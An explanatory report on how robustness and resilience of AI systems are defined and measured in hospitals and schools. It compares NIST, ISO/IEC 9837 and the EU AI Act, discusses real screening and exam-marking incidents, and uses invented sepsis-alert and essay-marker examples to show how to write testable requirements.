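# Robustness and Resilience of AI Systems in Healthcare and Education

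## What can go wrong with AI in hospitals and schools, and two ways of coping

Robustness and resilience keep an artificial intelligence (AI) system useful when something goes wrong. Robustness is how little the system's performance falls during a disturbance, before anyone repairs or changes anything. Resilience is how well the whole service around the system, including staff and suppliers, keeps its essential functions through a disturbance, foreseen or not, and recovers to an acceptable level. A disturbance is anything that can lower performance, such as a new scanner, misspelt text, an attack, a power cut or a supplier's collapse. Performance means how well the system does its task, not how fast, on a stated measure such as the share of true cases it flags.

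Official definitions of robustness and resilience conflict, but hospitals and schools face the same practical problem under any of them. *Enhancing Social Robots through Resilient AI* (Palmisano, Palestra and De Carolis, 2025) lists healthcare and education among the sensitive areas where AI needs both.

### What the systems do

Hospitals use predictive AI, which estimates something about a patient from data, and generative AI, which writes text. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 81% of US hospitals used AI. The most common use, at 73%, was software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. About 70% used AI to predict how inpatients would fare, such as whether they were about to deteriorate, and 55% used it to help interpret medical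 images. AI drafted messages to patients at 42% of hospitals, and 32% ran a chatbot for them. Hospitals with any AI had it in about nine of the survey's sixteen listed uses, often from more than one supplier, so a single hospital may have many separate systems that can fail.

Most figures on AI in schools describe teachers' use. About one in three teachers used AI at work in 2024, according to the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59% of school educators in the United States had used AI tools in the previous year. Teachers usually use AI to plan lessons. Fewer use it to teach or assess pupils. Euronews (2025) gave figures of 49% for helping pupils practise skills, 39% for adjusting the difficulty of materials, 29% for reviewing data on participation or performance, and 26% for marking.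 Schools and authorities also buy systems that run without a teacher's prompting, such as tutoring programs that choose a pupil's next exercise and early-warning tools that flag pupils at risk of failing or dropping out.

AI's most consequential use in education is marking exams. Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers in its state tests since December 2023 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). Developers built it by analysing thousands of human-marked answers, and it now scores roughly three-quarters of written responses (News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*). State officials distinguish it from chatbots such as ChatGPT because it does not learn from one answer to the next.

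This section uses two invented systems as examples. The first is a hospital alert that uses vital signs and blood results from the electronic record to estimate each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a runaway response to infection that can kill within hours. When the estimate passes a set threshold, a nurse's phone sounds and the nurse goes to examine the patient. The second is an essay marker in a secondary school. It marks the school's end-of-year English essays out of 20 and passes any it cannot score with confidence to a teacher. The marks help decide who enters the advanced course in September.

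### Model, system and service

People often use "the AI" to mean any of three things that can fail: the model, the system or the service. The model is the trained component, which in the sepsis alert estimates a patient's risk from their readings. The system is the model plus the software and data feeds around it, including the link to the laboratory and the program that rings the phone. The service is the system plus staff and procedures, including the nurse, the technician on call and the rule about how soon to examine the patient.

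A breast-screening study shows why it helps to distinguish robustness from resilience. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial AI tool that ran alongside routine screening in Aberdeen in 2023. Images from 4,992 women, 29.1% of the total, never reached the tool because an old coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Nothing was wrong with the model, but the system could not analyse these women's images.

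Screening continued because the researchers had added the AI on top of routine care, in which two people read every woman's mammograms. These readers found cancer at almost the same rate in the women affected by the error (10.2 per 1,000) as in the rest (10.3). A screening programme that had already replaced its second reader with AI would have had to find someone to read those 4,992 sets of images.

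### Shifts, attacks and outages

Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or adjust a model and the data it receives in use. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe a shift they detected while running Google's mammography AI at two London screening services in 2023. The AI's output did not affect anyone's care. The software scores each case and flags the woman for recall if the score passes a threshold, which the team had set using images from 2016. At one service the AI flagged 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other it flagged 12.3%, compared with 5.3%.

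The model could still tell cancers from healthy breasts. On a standard measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.98 on both the old and the new data. But the old threshold no longer suited the new images. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the tool had been live, many healthy women could have had an alarming flag on their record before anyone intervened.

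Equipment can also cause a shift. In older data from the same project, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older machine from the same manufacturer. A later study across several sites and vendors reached the conclusion in its title, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. For this reason, de Vries and colleagues paused all changes to the imaging machines during their study in Aberdeen, a precaution few hospitals could maintain for years.

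In education, the equivalent is a new kind of question or a different group of pupils. When Texas first used its scoring engine, the number of pupils with zeros on writing questions jumped, and critics blamed the computer. Officials pointed to other causes, including the many pupils retaking the exam. Either side could have been right, since scores alone don't show whether a group of resitting pupils scores low because their writing is weaker or because it differs from the answers in the engine's training data.

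An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model err. In a hospital, an attacker could change a scan so slightly that a radiologist would see no difference, but the image-reading software would miss a tumour. Fooling essay-marking software in a school takes far less skill, since a pupil who learns that it rewards length and rare words can pad an essay with both to get a higher mark.

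In an outage, all or part of the system stops. The Aberdeen session error was a partial outage, while a tutoring program that goes offline the evening before an exam is a full one. People tend to notice a full outage quickly. Faults are harder to spot when the system keeps producing output. In Massachusetts, a temporary technical problem led an AI system to give wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 state-test essays across 145 districts, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report. That is about one essay in 540, too few to noticeably change a state average.

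### Degraded modes and fallbacks

A service can prepare for these problems in two ways. One is a degraded mode, a reduced but acceptable way of working while the full system is impaired. If the laboratory link fails, the sepsis alert might keep running on vital signs alone, with a notice to the wards that it will miss more cases. A school whose essay-marking software is malfunctioning might release the marks it trusts on time and label the rest provisional.

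A fallback takes over when the AI is unavailable or can't be trusted. It can be a simpler rule, another model, or people working without AI. Kelly and colleagues conclude that a screening service using AI as its second reader would still need a human second reader available, because the software cannot process every case. TNS's *Details Emerge on Automated Grading of Texas' STAAR Tests* reports that Texas sends answers to human markers when its engine scores them with low confidence.

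Human fallbacks have limited capacity, though. A spokesman for the Texas Education Agency told Menchaca that marking every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The agency was defending its own choice of system, so the figures may be too high. Texas has people to score the doubtful answers, but even if the true figures were half as large, it could not switch the whole test from its scoring engine to people in the middle of an exam season.

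### The shape of a dip

Engineers often picture this as a graph of performance over time. The line is level until a disturbance, then drops, stays low for a while, climbs as people or software fix the problem, and levels off again. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), which covers AI that runs on scattered local devices, has a figure of this kind, in which a system absorbs the disturbance, recovers and adapts.

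A second, flat line can mark the lowest acceptable performance. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) uses this minimum to sort operation into normal, degraded and interrupted states. A degraded mode keeps the service in the middle state, below its intended performance but above the minimum.

Robustness describes how far a system's performance falls before anyone intervenes. Resilience describes what still works when performance is lowest, how long performance stays reduced, and the level at which it settles. Some researchers draw the boundary differently. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), which is about software that helps run power grids, counts both the size of the fall and its duration as part of resilience, and derives numerical measures from them.

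A system does not have to return to its original state after a disruption. *One year in a forest* (2026), a study of robots navigating subarctic woodland, uses two terms from the mechanics of materials to describe recovery, which is elastic if the system returns to its earlier state and plastic if it stays changed. A good recovery can also involve a new way of working. *Understanding resilience* (2022), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of an ant colony in a new habitat, which survives by reorganising itself and would fare worse if it kept its former structure. A hospital that comes out of an outage with a different supplier and a better paper checklist has recovered in the same sense.

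The shape of the graph also depends on whether it plots the performance of the AI system or of the screening service. For the 4,992 women in Aberdeen, the AI system's line would drop to zero, while the screening service's line would barely move.

A system can therefore have either property without the other. The invented sepsis alert, for example, could be robust to everything its buyers had tested while the service around it had almost no resilience. Suppose its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, falls only from 80% to 78% with missing blood results and new bedside monitors. Then a faulty update stops the alert working at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, and no message reaches the wards. The nurses gave up their own four-hourly sepsis checks a year ago because the alert seemed to make them redundant, and the supplier's help desk is closed until Monday.

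The essay marker could show the opposite pattern, a fragile model in a resilient service. Suppose its marks match the teachers' for 90% of ordinary essays but only 60% of essays with many spelling mistakes, which are a common problem. The software counts misspellings and holds back its marks on those essays, and two teachers have set aside a week to mark them. Every pupil therefore has a reliable mark by results day.

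### Same pressures, different clocks

In both hospitals and schools, the stakes are high and the people affected by AI cannot easily opt out. The Aberdeen researchers did let women opt out of their study, and 93 of 17,421 did, but a feverish patient on a ward does not choose whether an alert is running, and a pupil cannot ask for a different state exam. Staff are also scarce in both places, which is often why AI is used. Kelly and colleagues cite a worldwide shortage of radiologists, and Texas adopted a system that needs far fewer human markers.

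Healthcare and education differ most in timing. A missed case of sepsis can do lasting harm the same night, so a repair that takes two days comes too late for that patient. Some clinical harm is slower, and De Vries and colleagues will need three years of follow-up to learn which cancers the screening missed. But a hospital has no quiet season, so its fallback has to be ready at any hour.

Harm from AI in schools builds slowly, and its severity depends on the school calendar. A tutoring program's failure could lower a pupil's grade in exam week but may affect nobody in August. People also tend to discover errors late and by chance. In Massachusetts, a teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores in mid-July, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The district's assistant superintendent re-marked an essay that had received zero out of seven and gave it a six.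 The state sets aside a period each year for districts to report such discrepancies, but correcting them depended on someone rereading the essays.

Texas schools requested 64,489 rescores of written reading answers in spring 2026, up from 2,758 in spring 2024, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had first marked 58% of the scores that rose, and people 42%. Since computers mark about three-quarters of all written answers, those shares do not show that the engine is worse than human markers. The comparison is rough, because schools chose which scores to challenge and people mark the answers that the engine scored with the least confidence. The director of a Texas school-accountability centre told Menchaca that requests surged because more superintendents knew they could ask. Unless marking was far more accurate in 2024, many wrong scores from that year probably remain uncorrected.

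## How standards, law and research define the two properties

Standards bodies, lawmakers and researchers disagree about how robustness and resilience are related. The US government's standards agency treats them as separate properties. The newest international standard on resilience describes robustness as one way to achieve resilience. The European Union's AI Act does nearly the reverse, explaining robustness in terms of being resilient. A supplier can therefore truthfully call a product resilient while using a definition its customer doesn't know.

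### NIST: two separate properties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It places robustness under "valid and reliable", alongside accuracy, and resilience under "secure and resilient", alongside protection against attacks.

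NIST defines robustness, following an international vocabulary, as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that a robust system should also minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. A sepsis alert that switched itself off on a children's ward where nobody had tested it might therefore count as partly robust, even though it would find no cases there.

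The account of resilience contains two different ideas. It first describes a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected events, or at least keep its functions and degrade "safely and gracefully" when it must. A few lines later, it defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". A system that collapses and recovers within an hour fits only the second description, while one that never falters fits the first but has no occasion to show that it can recover.

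NIST's online glossary lists about ten definitions of resilience, some about computer systems under attack and others about whole organisations or national infrastructure. In *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) combined them into one definition with three parts: anticipating trouble, maintaining essential functions during it, and recovering full capability in a time that suits the mission. They also argued that no AI system is resilient if its users fundamentally mistrust it. This is a reasonable requirement for hospitals and schools, but it would be hard to include in an acceptance test.

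### ISO/IEC 9837: robustness inside resilience

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 9837 in June 2026. It covers engineered systems in general, including services, and not AI in particular. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026) broadly describes resilience as being able to avoid, withstand and recover from adversity. The Danish edition, Dansk Standard's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), gives the formal definition in English as the "ability to provide required capability in the face of adversity". Adversity is anything that can degrade that capability. According to a note, the capability people require under adversity can differ from what they require on a normal day, which allows for a degraded mode.

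The standard's end goals are avoiding, withstanding and recovering. Below them are fourteen "means objectives", including robustness, anticipation, graceful degradation and service continuity, and below those are techniques such as keeping a human in the loop. The standard defines robustness as whatever lets a system keep working correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The draft, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), has the same definition. Most AI researchers use the word more broadly, in a sense closer to the standard's term "withstanding", which means resisting a loss of capability under stress.

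According to the draft, engineers first used "resilience" to mean recovery, then broadened it to include withstanding stress and, most recently, avoiding trouble altogether. Under the draft's definition, a system is resilient if it achieves one or more of these three goals, so a system that resists well but never recovers could still qualify. The Danish title translates "systems resilience" as *systemrobusthed*, or system robustness, which suggests that the translators also found the two properties hard to separate.

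ISO/IEC 25059, a separate quality standard for AI, defines robustness as the "degree" to which an AI system goes on giving correct results "under any circumstances", as quoted by arc42, a software-architecture project. No system is correct in all circumstances, so the definition is usable only because of the word "degree". The standard also has a note on the word "performance", which software engineers usually use to mean speed and AI developers use to mean how well a system does its task. A supplier who promises no loss of performance during an outage may therefore be promising only that the system will respond as quickly as before.

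### The AI Act: robustness explained by resilience

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, titled "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity", applies to high-risk systems, a legal class that includes AI for emergency triage and for marking exams. The title doesn't mention resilience, but under paragraph 4, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may arise inside them or in their environment, particularly when they interact with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Later in the same paragraph, the term is "robustness", which "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which can include "backup or fail-safe plans". Paragraph 5 uses "resilient" again, this time for attacks by outsiders.

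Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, links the two words more directly. The copy on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, *Recital 75*, first calls "technical robustness" a key requirement, then says that high-risk systems "should be resilient in relation to harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" caused by limitations in the system or its surroundings, including unexpected situations. One measure it suggests is a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its own operation when it meets an anomaly or operates outside preset limits.

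The Act requires robustness, which consists mostly of resilience to faults. Backup plans, which ISO/IEC 9837 places under resilience, count towards robustness in the Act. Neither passage expressly requires a system to return to normal after a fault. Article 15 comes closest in its rules on attacks, which require providers to include, where appropriate, measures to detect, respond to and resolve them. A lawyer could argue that "as resilient as possible" implies recovery, but a hospital that wants a recovery time would be wise to put one in its contract.

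EU lawmakers have used "resilience" more broadly elsewhere. Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, quotes European Commission definitions for critical entities, the organisations that run essential services. In these definitions, resilience includes preventing, resisting, absorbing and recovering from an incident. A hospital subject to both sets of rules would have to interpret the word differently under each.

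### Older meanings

Ecologists used resilience as a technical term long before anyone applied it to AI. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, contrasted engineered devices, which work in a narrow range of predictable conditions and are expected to hold steady, with natural systems, which keep meeting the unexpected and whose persistence is what matters. One of Holling's examples is a small crater lake in Italy that kept its low productivity for many centuries while the land around it turned from steppe to grassland to forest. In about 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia, which subtly altered the drainage, and the lake quickly changed to a different condition. Holling concluded that natural systems can absorb a great deal of change, up to a limit.

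Holling called a quick return to the starting point "stability", according to Psych Safety's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, a summary of his paper. He wanted to distinguish resilience from this kind of rebound, which many engineers now call resilience.

The term "resilience" had become so popular by 2015 that the engineer David Woods sorted its technical uses into four meanings in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*: rebound from trauma, robustness, "graceful extensibility", and network architectures that can keep adapting as conditions change. Woods's own work concerns graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past its limits. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse just beyond those limits. Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016)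 gives the example of an emergency department that keeps going after a mass-casualty event by finding new resources and changing its priorities.

Woods also warns that most systems are more brittle than the people in charge of them believe. Staff quietly make up for the weaknesses, which hides the need for spare capacity, and managers under pressure then cut that capacity. The hypothetical hospital whose nurses gave up their own sepsis checks made this mistake.

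### How AI researchers use the words

Some researchers distinguish robustness from resilience by the size of the disturbance. Khattak, Subasri and colleagues (2023), in *MLHOps*, a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, call a system reliable if it works satisfactorily under unaltered conditions, robust if it does so despite changes such as dataset shift, and resilient if it does so despite a major disruption. They took this scheme from a short president's message in an engineering society's magazine. Their example of a major disruption is an adversarial attack, which fits poorly because an attacker may alter a scan too slightly for anyone to see. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat such attacks as a robustness problem, as most machine-learning researchers do.

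Other definitions depend on which part of the system responds to a problem. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (2024) defines resilience as the ability of the whole pipeline to keep running, or quickly resume, after a hardware failure or software bug. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses resilience to mean fault tolerance. It says that adversarial inputs may be a robustness problem at first, but become a resilience problem once they exceed what the model's robustness can handle, because another part of the system then has to limit the damage.

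*Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez, 2024) defines resilient AI as AI that can adapt and react, by itself or with some human help, to "unprecedented, uncertain, or undesired situations" in the real world, both in training and in use. Such a system adapts by using new information to update what it has learned, and reacts by giving the user information that helps with the decision, such as a warning that its output is uncertain.

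Sáez and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency call about a 20-year-old student struggling to breathe. The triage software indicates that her life is not in danger, the dispatcher sends a basic ambulance, and she dies on the way to hospital of a blood clot in the lung. She had recently started taking oral contraceptives, but nobody had entered this information. They ask whether the software should have warned of high uncertainty or requested more information. A model can be stable on every input its developers tested and still fail such a patient by answering too confidently. Sáez and colleagues note that under Article 15(4) the designer decides how to provide resilience, and that the simplest way would be for the system to stop or warn its users.

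Freiesleben and Grote offer the most exact definition of robustness. They argue that calling a model "robust" means little until someone has specified four things. The target is whatever should stay stable, often the model's performance in use. The modifier is what might change, such as the X-ray machine. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. In symbols, target T is robust to modifier M over domain D, with tolerance α, if

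d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d measures the distance between two values of the target, and do(M) = m means setting the modifier to the value m. A model might therefore be robust to three makes of X-ray machine but fragile with a fourth. The acceptable change in the target would be smaller for a tool that advises doctors than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers, because the stakes are higher.

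Researchers also give different names to the same engineering work. Data augmentation means adding altered copies of examples to the training data, such as X-rays with the contrast changed. Freiesleben and Grote treat it as a way to improve robustness. Palmisano and colleagues, writing about social robots, call it the main way to build in resilience during data preparation, because it exposes the model to faulty and incomplete inputs. Freiesleben and Grote also list retraining among the ways to prepare a model for natural shifts in its data, while Sáez and colleagues consider such updating central to resilience. A buyer who asks two suppliers about "resilience features" may therefore get two lists that barely overlap, or the same list under different names.

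### Four lines of division

*A Resilience Glossary Shaped by Context* (Mentges et al., 2023) found that terms related to resilience still contradict and overlap one another, and did not claim to offer the "right" definition. But most of the disagreement concerns four issues.

One way to distinguish the two properties is to define robustness as resisting disruption and resilience as recovering from it. This distinction is the easiest to see on a graph of performance. It doesn't fully define the two terms, because NIST and ISO/IEC both include withstanding disruption in resilience.

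Another approach separates foreseen events from unforeseen ones. NIST, Woods, and Sáez and colleagues all associate resilience with surprise, which is reasonable because nobody can test for an event they haven't thought of. But what counts as a surprise varies between people and over time. A laboratory manager may have spent months planning a change that surprises the AI's supplier, and an event that surprises a hospital this year can be in its test plan next year.

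The size of the disturbance, which Khattak and colleagues use, is the weakest of the four criteria because it doesn't reliably indicate how much a patient or pupil will be affected. A tiny change to an image can produce a completely wrong answer, while a day-long power cut during the August school holidays may do no harm to an essay-marking system.

The last distinction is between the model and the whole service. Freiesleben and Grote concentrate on the model. Eigner and colleagues insist that technology is always part of a society, and the ISO/IEC draft notes that a system's resilience often depends on the other systems that support and repair it. This distinction is probably the most useful one for a hospital or school because it shows who has to act. A provider can improve a model, but only the deployer can arrange for someone to be on duty when it fails.

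### One new blood analyser, several verdicts

In another version of the invented sepsis alert example, the nurses have kept their own four-hourly checks. On a Monday, the hospital's laboratory starts using a new blood analyser. Its readings for lactate, which often rises in sepsis, are about 15% lower than the old machine's for the same sample. Every result is valid on the new machine's scale, but the developers trained the alert on results from the old one.

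The alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 68%, below the 75% the hospital had been willing to accept. The nurses' checks catch some of the patients the alert misses, so the share of sepsis patients whom a nurse examines in time falls less, from 92% to 88%, and stays above the hospital's minimum of 85%. No warning appears. On Wednesday of the following week, a laboratory scientist whose job does not include watching the alert notices that it is sounding less often and rings the technical team. They add a conversion for lactate the same day, and sensitivity returns to 80%.

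| Definition | Robust? | Resilient? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | No, performance fell | The alert returned to normal but did not withstand the change |
| Dansk Standard (ISO/IEC 9837) | No, if the new scale counts as a stressful condition | Yes for the ward, doubtful for the alert alone |
| European Commission (AI Act) | Depends on what the provider could have built in | Part of the same question |
| Khattak and colleagues | No, it failed under dataset shift | Does not arise, since this is no major disruption |
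| Sáez and colleagues | No separate test | No, the alert neither adapted nor warned anyone |
| Freiesleben and Grote | No at a tolerance of 5 points, yes at 15 | No test |
| Woods | No separate test | Some evidence that it is, from the scientist's phone call |
| Working definitions | No, a 12-point fall against 5 allowed | Yes, the service stayed above its minimum and recovered in nine days |

Under most of the definitions that test robustness separately, the alert was not robust. The exceptions are the AI Act, which sets no fixed limit on how far performance may fall, and Freiesleben and Grote's definition, under which the alert would pass if the tolerance were set wide enough. This is a good reason to agree on the tolerance before the test.

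The verdicts on resilience differ much more. Because people did all the adapting, the alert clearly fails Sáez and colleagues' definition, while the service passes the working definition. Under NIST's definition, the result depends on which sentence the assessor uses and on whether a replacement that the laboratory had planned counts as "unexpected". Under the ISO/IEC definition, it depends on what the assessor counts as part of the system. The ward kept providing what the hospital required of it, but the alert on its own fell below its minimum for nine days. The alert did recover, and that might be enough to pass, since the draft's test is to achieve one or more of the three goals.

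Under the AI Act, the argument would be about the provider's choices. A difference in scale between two analysers looks like an "inconsistency" in the alert's environment. A simple check on incoming results could have detected the overnight drop in average lactate, so a regulator might well ask why the provider had not included one. The nurses' checks would help the provider's case less, since Article 15 governs how providers design and develop the system. Woods would probably be most interested in the scientist, because the hospital coped partly thanks to something she did outside her job, and it can't assume that she will be there next time.

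### Which word should contain the other?

The argument for treating robustness as part of resilience is that people depend on the whole service. A patient with sepsis needs a nurse to come in time, whether because the model still worked with the new analyser or because the nurse was doing the rounds anyway. If robustness is only one of fourteen means of achieving resilience, the hospital can compare it with the others and spend its money where it helps most. This approach also guards against the common mistake of buying a well-tested model and assuming nothing more is needed. Its weakness is that resilience is so broad that a single verdict of "resilient" for the ward would hide the alert's 12-point fall, and the nurses might go on compensating for a poor product for years.

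The reverse arrangement suits product law because a regulator needs a property that the provider can build in and be held responsible for. A provider cannot control a hospital's rota, but it can include a backup model or a safe way to stop, so it makes sense to count those towards the product's robustness. There is also a formal argument for this arrangement, since nearly anything can be the target in Freiesleben and Grote's scheme. If the target is the share of sepsis patients seen in time, averaged over a year, that share barely changes when a service recovers quickly, so the service counts as robust. Resilience would then simply be robustness measured on a bigger system over a longer period.

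That argument has two gaps. Somebody has to specify the domain, and they can't include an event that nobody foresaw. Averaging also hides a temporary drop in performance. Nine bad days barely change a yearly figure, though they may matter greatly to the patients admitted on those days.

A more practical reason to keep the terms separate is that they call for different evidence. A supplier can measure robustness before the sale by running the model on stored blood results and rescaling the lactate. Resilience depends partly on whether a laboratory scientist will pick up the phone and how long a conversion takes to install, which nobody can learn from stored data. The two properties also have different remedies, and different people are responsible for them. One can be present without the other, as with the alert and the ward. The objection is that the two are harder to separate in real systems,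 particularly when software repairs itself.

### The working definitions and where they overlap

The working definitions treat robustness and resilience as separate properties. Robustness covers only the fall in performance before anyone repairs or changes anything. This is close to Freiesleben and Grote's definition, with performance as the target and the disturbance as the modifier. The tester has to state the disturbance, so a system cannot be called robust in general, and the size of a disturbance needs no special treatment.

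The official definition closest to the working definition of resilience is in NIST's glossary. It describes an information system that keeps its essential capabilities under stress, even in a degraded state, and recovers in a time that suits the mission. The working definition covers the service rather than just the information system, because staff do much of the recovery work in hospitals and schools. It requires a return to "an acceptable level" instead of normal function, because a good recovery can leave a service changed. ISO/IEC 9837 also allows for this, since recovery under that standard can be less than, equal to or greater than what the system lost.

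These definitions overlap because robustness contributes to resilience, much as it does in ISO/IEC 9837. If the alert had worked correctly with the new analyser, the ward would have kept its essential functions without effort from anyone. The two properties differ mainly in how they are measured and who is responsible for them. An assessor who adds a robustness score to a resilience score would count some of the same benefit twice.

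Automatic repair is harder to classify. Suppose the alert detected the drop in lactate and rescaled the results itself within a minute. By the strict wording, this is a change, so it counts as a very fast recovery and belongs to resilience. The tester would measure robustness with the correction switched off, which also shows the hospital what to expect if the correction fails. But if the model has always filled in missing blood results with an estimate, its behaviour doesn't change when a result goes missing, so the effect belongs to robustness.

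Abstention affects both robustness and resilience. When the invented essay marker withholds marks from badly misspelt essays, its marks on the remaining essays look more accurate, which makes it seem more robust than it is. Two teachers mark the withheld essays, and they are part of the service's resilience. A school therefore needs to know both how many essays the software passed to teachers and how accurately it marked the rest.

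Finally, ISO/IEC 9837 includes avoiding trouble in resilience, but the working definitions do not directly count it. If the laboratory had warned the technical team a month ahead, the team could have installed the conversion before the first sample went through the new analyser. Sensitivity would not have fallen, so there would have been no dip to measure. The Aberdeen researchers took a similar precaution by pausing all changes to their imaging machines. Such precautions are often the cheapest protection available, so a hospital or school using these definitions has to ask about them separately.

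## Writing requirements that can be tested

A hospital or school that has settled what it means by robustness and resilience still has to decide how much of each it needs. One form of requirement suits robustness:

> Under disturbance D within range r, measure M falls by no more than x, overall and in each named group.

Resilience needs a different one:

> After any loss of function, including one nobody listed in advance, the service stays at or above level S, someone responsible learns of the loss within time t1, and the service returns to an acceptable level within time t2.

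Both times run from the start of the loss.

The robustness form has a blank for each of the four parts of Freiesleben and Grote's definition, and adds one for the groups. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* and arrived at similar parts, concluding that a robustness claim has to identify the system, the behaviour that must hold, the conditions and the pass mark. They also asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 proposed rules for robustness audits, and 81% of the ratings were favourable. Nobody has yet tried the rules in a real audit, so the survey shows only that practitioners find them sensible.

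Filling in the blanks takes five steps: defining the boundary of the service, naming the function that must continue, listing the disturbances, setting the tolerances, and naming who acts when the service breaches a tolerance.

### Why only one form needs a list

A robustness test compares performance with and without a disturbance, so somebody has to say what the disturbance is and how strong it gets.

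A resilience requirement should cover any cause of failure, not just those on a list. Suppose a contract promises to restore an alert within 12 hours of a power cut, a network failure or a cyberattack. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the wards lose the same alert, but nobody has promised to restore it. The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 9837 advises engineers to understand what the system must provide and how to restore it, "whatever the source of failure", because they cannot always know in advance what will go wrong.

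British banks and insurers already work this way. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022), they must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, the most disruption they could tolerate, measured in time and sometimes also in volume. When setting this limit, they must assume a disruption will happen and ignore its cause and probability.

A limit that covers "any loss of function" can still be tested. The regulator keeps causes out of the limit but uses them in the tests. Firms try out "severe but plausible" scenarios, including some in which they expect to exceed their tolerance. A hospital can run an even simpler test by switching the alert off for an exercise, without specifying a cause.

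The requirement still has an outer limit, since the regulator accepts that some firms could not stay within tolerance without power or telecommunications. A hospital can state its own limit as the resources it has left, such as half the usual nurses on each ward, instead of listing causes.

### Why the numbers depend on the setting

No general standard can supply x, S or the two times. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. The AI Act requires robustness without specifying how to measure it or what score passes, and leaves both to technical standards. When they wrote, in November 2025, most of the planned standards were meant to cover all kinds of AI.

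They separate "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", and say that the answers to both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A filter for children's videos should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it blocks many harmless films. A shoplifting detector's false alarms are acceptable if it catches most thieves. The sepsis alert is closer to the shoplifting detector, as long as nurses don't start ignoring it.

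Tamponi and colleagues' main example compares two studies of image-reading software. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer model with six kinds of adversarial attack. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from China and tested it on American ones. Tamponi and colleagues take this as evidence that similar systems can need very different tests. The example is weaker than the argument, because the kidney model's training and test images also came from different sources. The difference in tests may reflect each research team's interests more than each clinic's needs.

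They propose general standards for shared terms, more specific standards for each field, and a regularly updated collection of good tests. The European Commission's research centre has preferred a small number of general requirements, with sector rules only where strictly necessary. General rules are easier to maintain and harder for an industry to weaken. But a rule that covers both exam marking and tumour detection can hardly specify how many percentage points of performance either may lose, so for now the buyer has to set that limit.

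### Fixing the boundary and naming the function

The boundary should include everything the service needs to work. For the sepsis alert, that means the bedside monitors, the laboratory link, the model, the phones, the nurses and the supplier's help desk, but not treatment after the nurse's examination. The Prudential Regulation Authority calls identifying these dependencies "mapping". It expects the mapping to cover people and buildings as well as technology, and a bank remains responsible when its supplier fails.

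It is easy to overlook suppliers when writing requirements. None of the 43 rules that Owotogbe and colleagues drew from the literature dealt specifically with parts that another organisation controls, and the researchers added one after two survey respondents pointed out the gap. Under the new rule, auditors identify these parts and state how far a lack of access to them limits the conclusion.

The function should be something that a patient or pupil would miss. "A nurse examines patients with sepsis in time" is better than "The alert is running", because an alert can run without detecting anyone with sepsis. It also leaves the hospital free to achieve the function without AI. For the essay marker, the function is that every pupil has a sound final mark on results day.

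### Listing the disturbances

The ISO/IEC draft describes adversity by its source, predictability and severity. A list for the two invented systems might begin like this:

| System | Disturbance | Source | Likelihood | Severity if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Lactate reads up to 15% higher or lower | New blood analyser | Every few years | High |
| Sepsis alert | Blood results arrive late or not at all | Laboratory link, busy staff | Weekly | Medium |
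| Sepsis alert | Many patients have flu, which can resemble sepsis | Season | Every winter | Medium, mostly false alarms |
| Essay marker | Many misspelt words | Pupils | Every year | High for those pupils |
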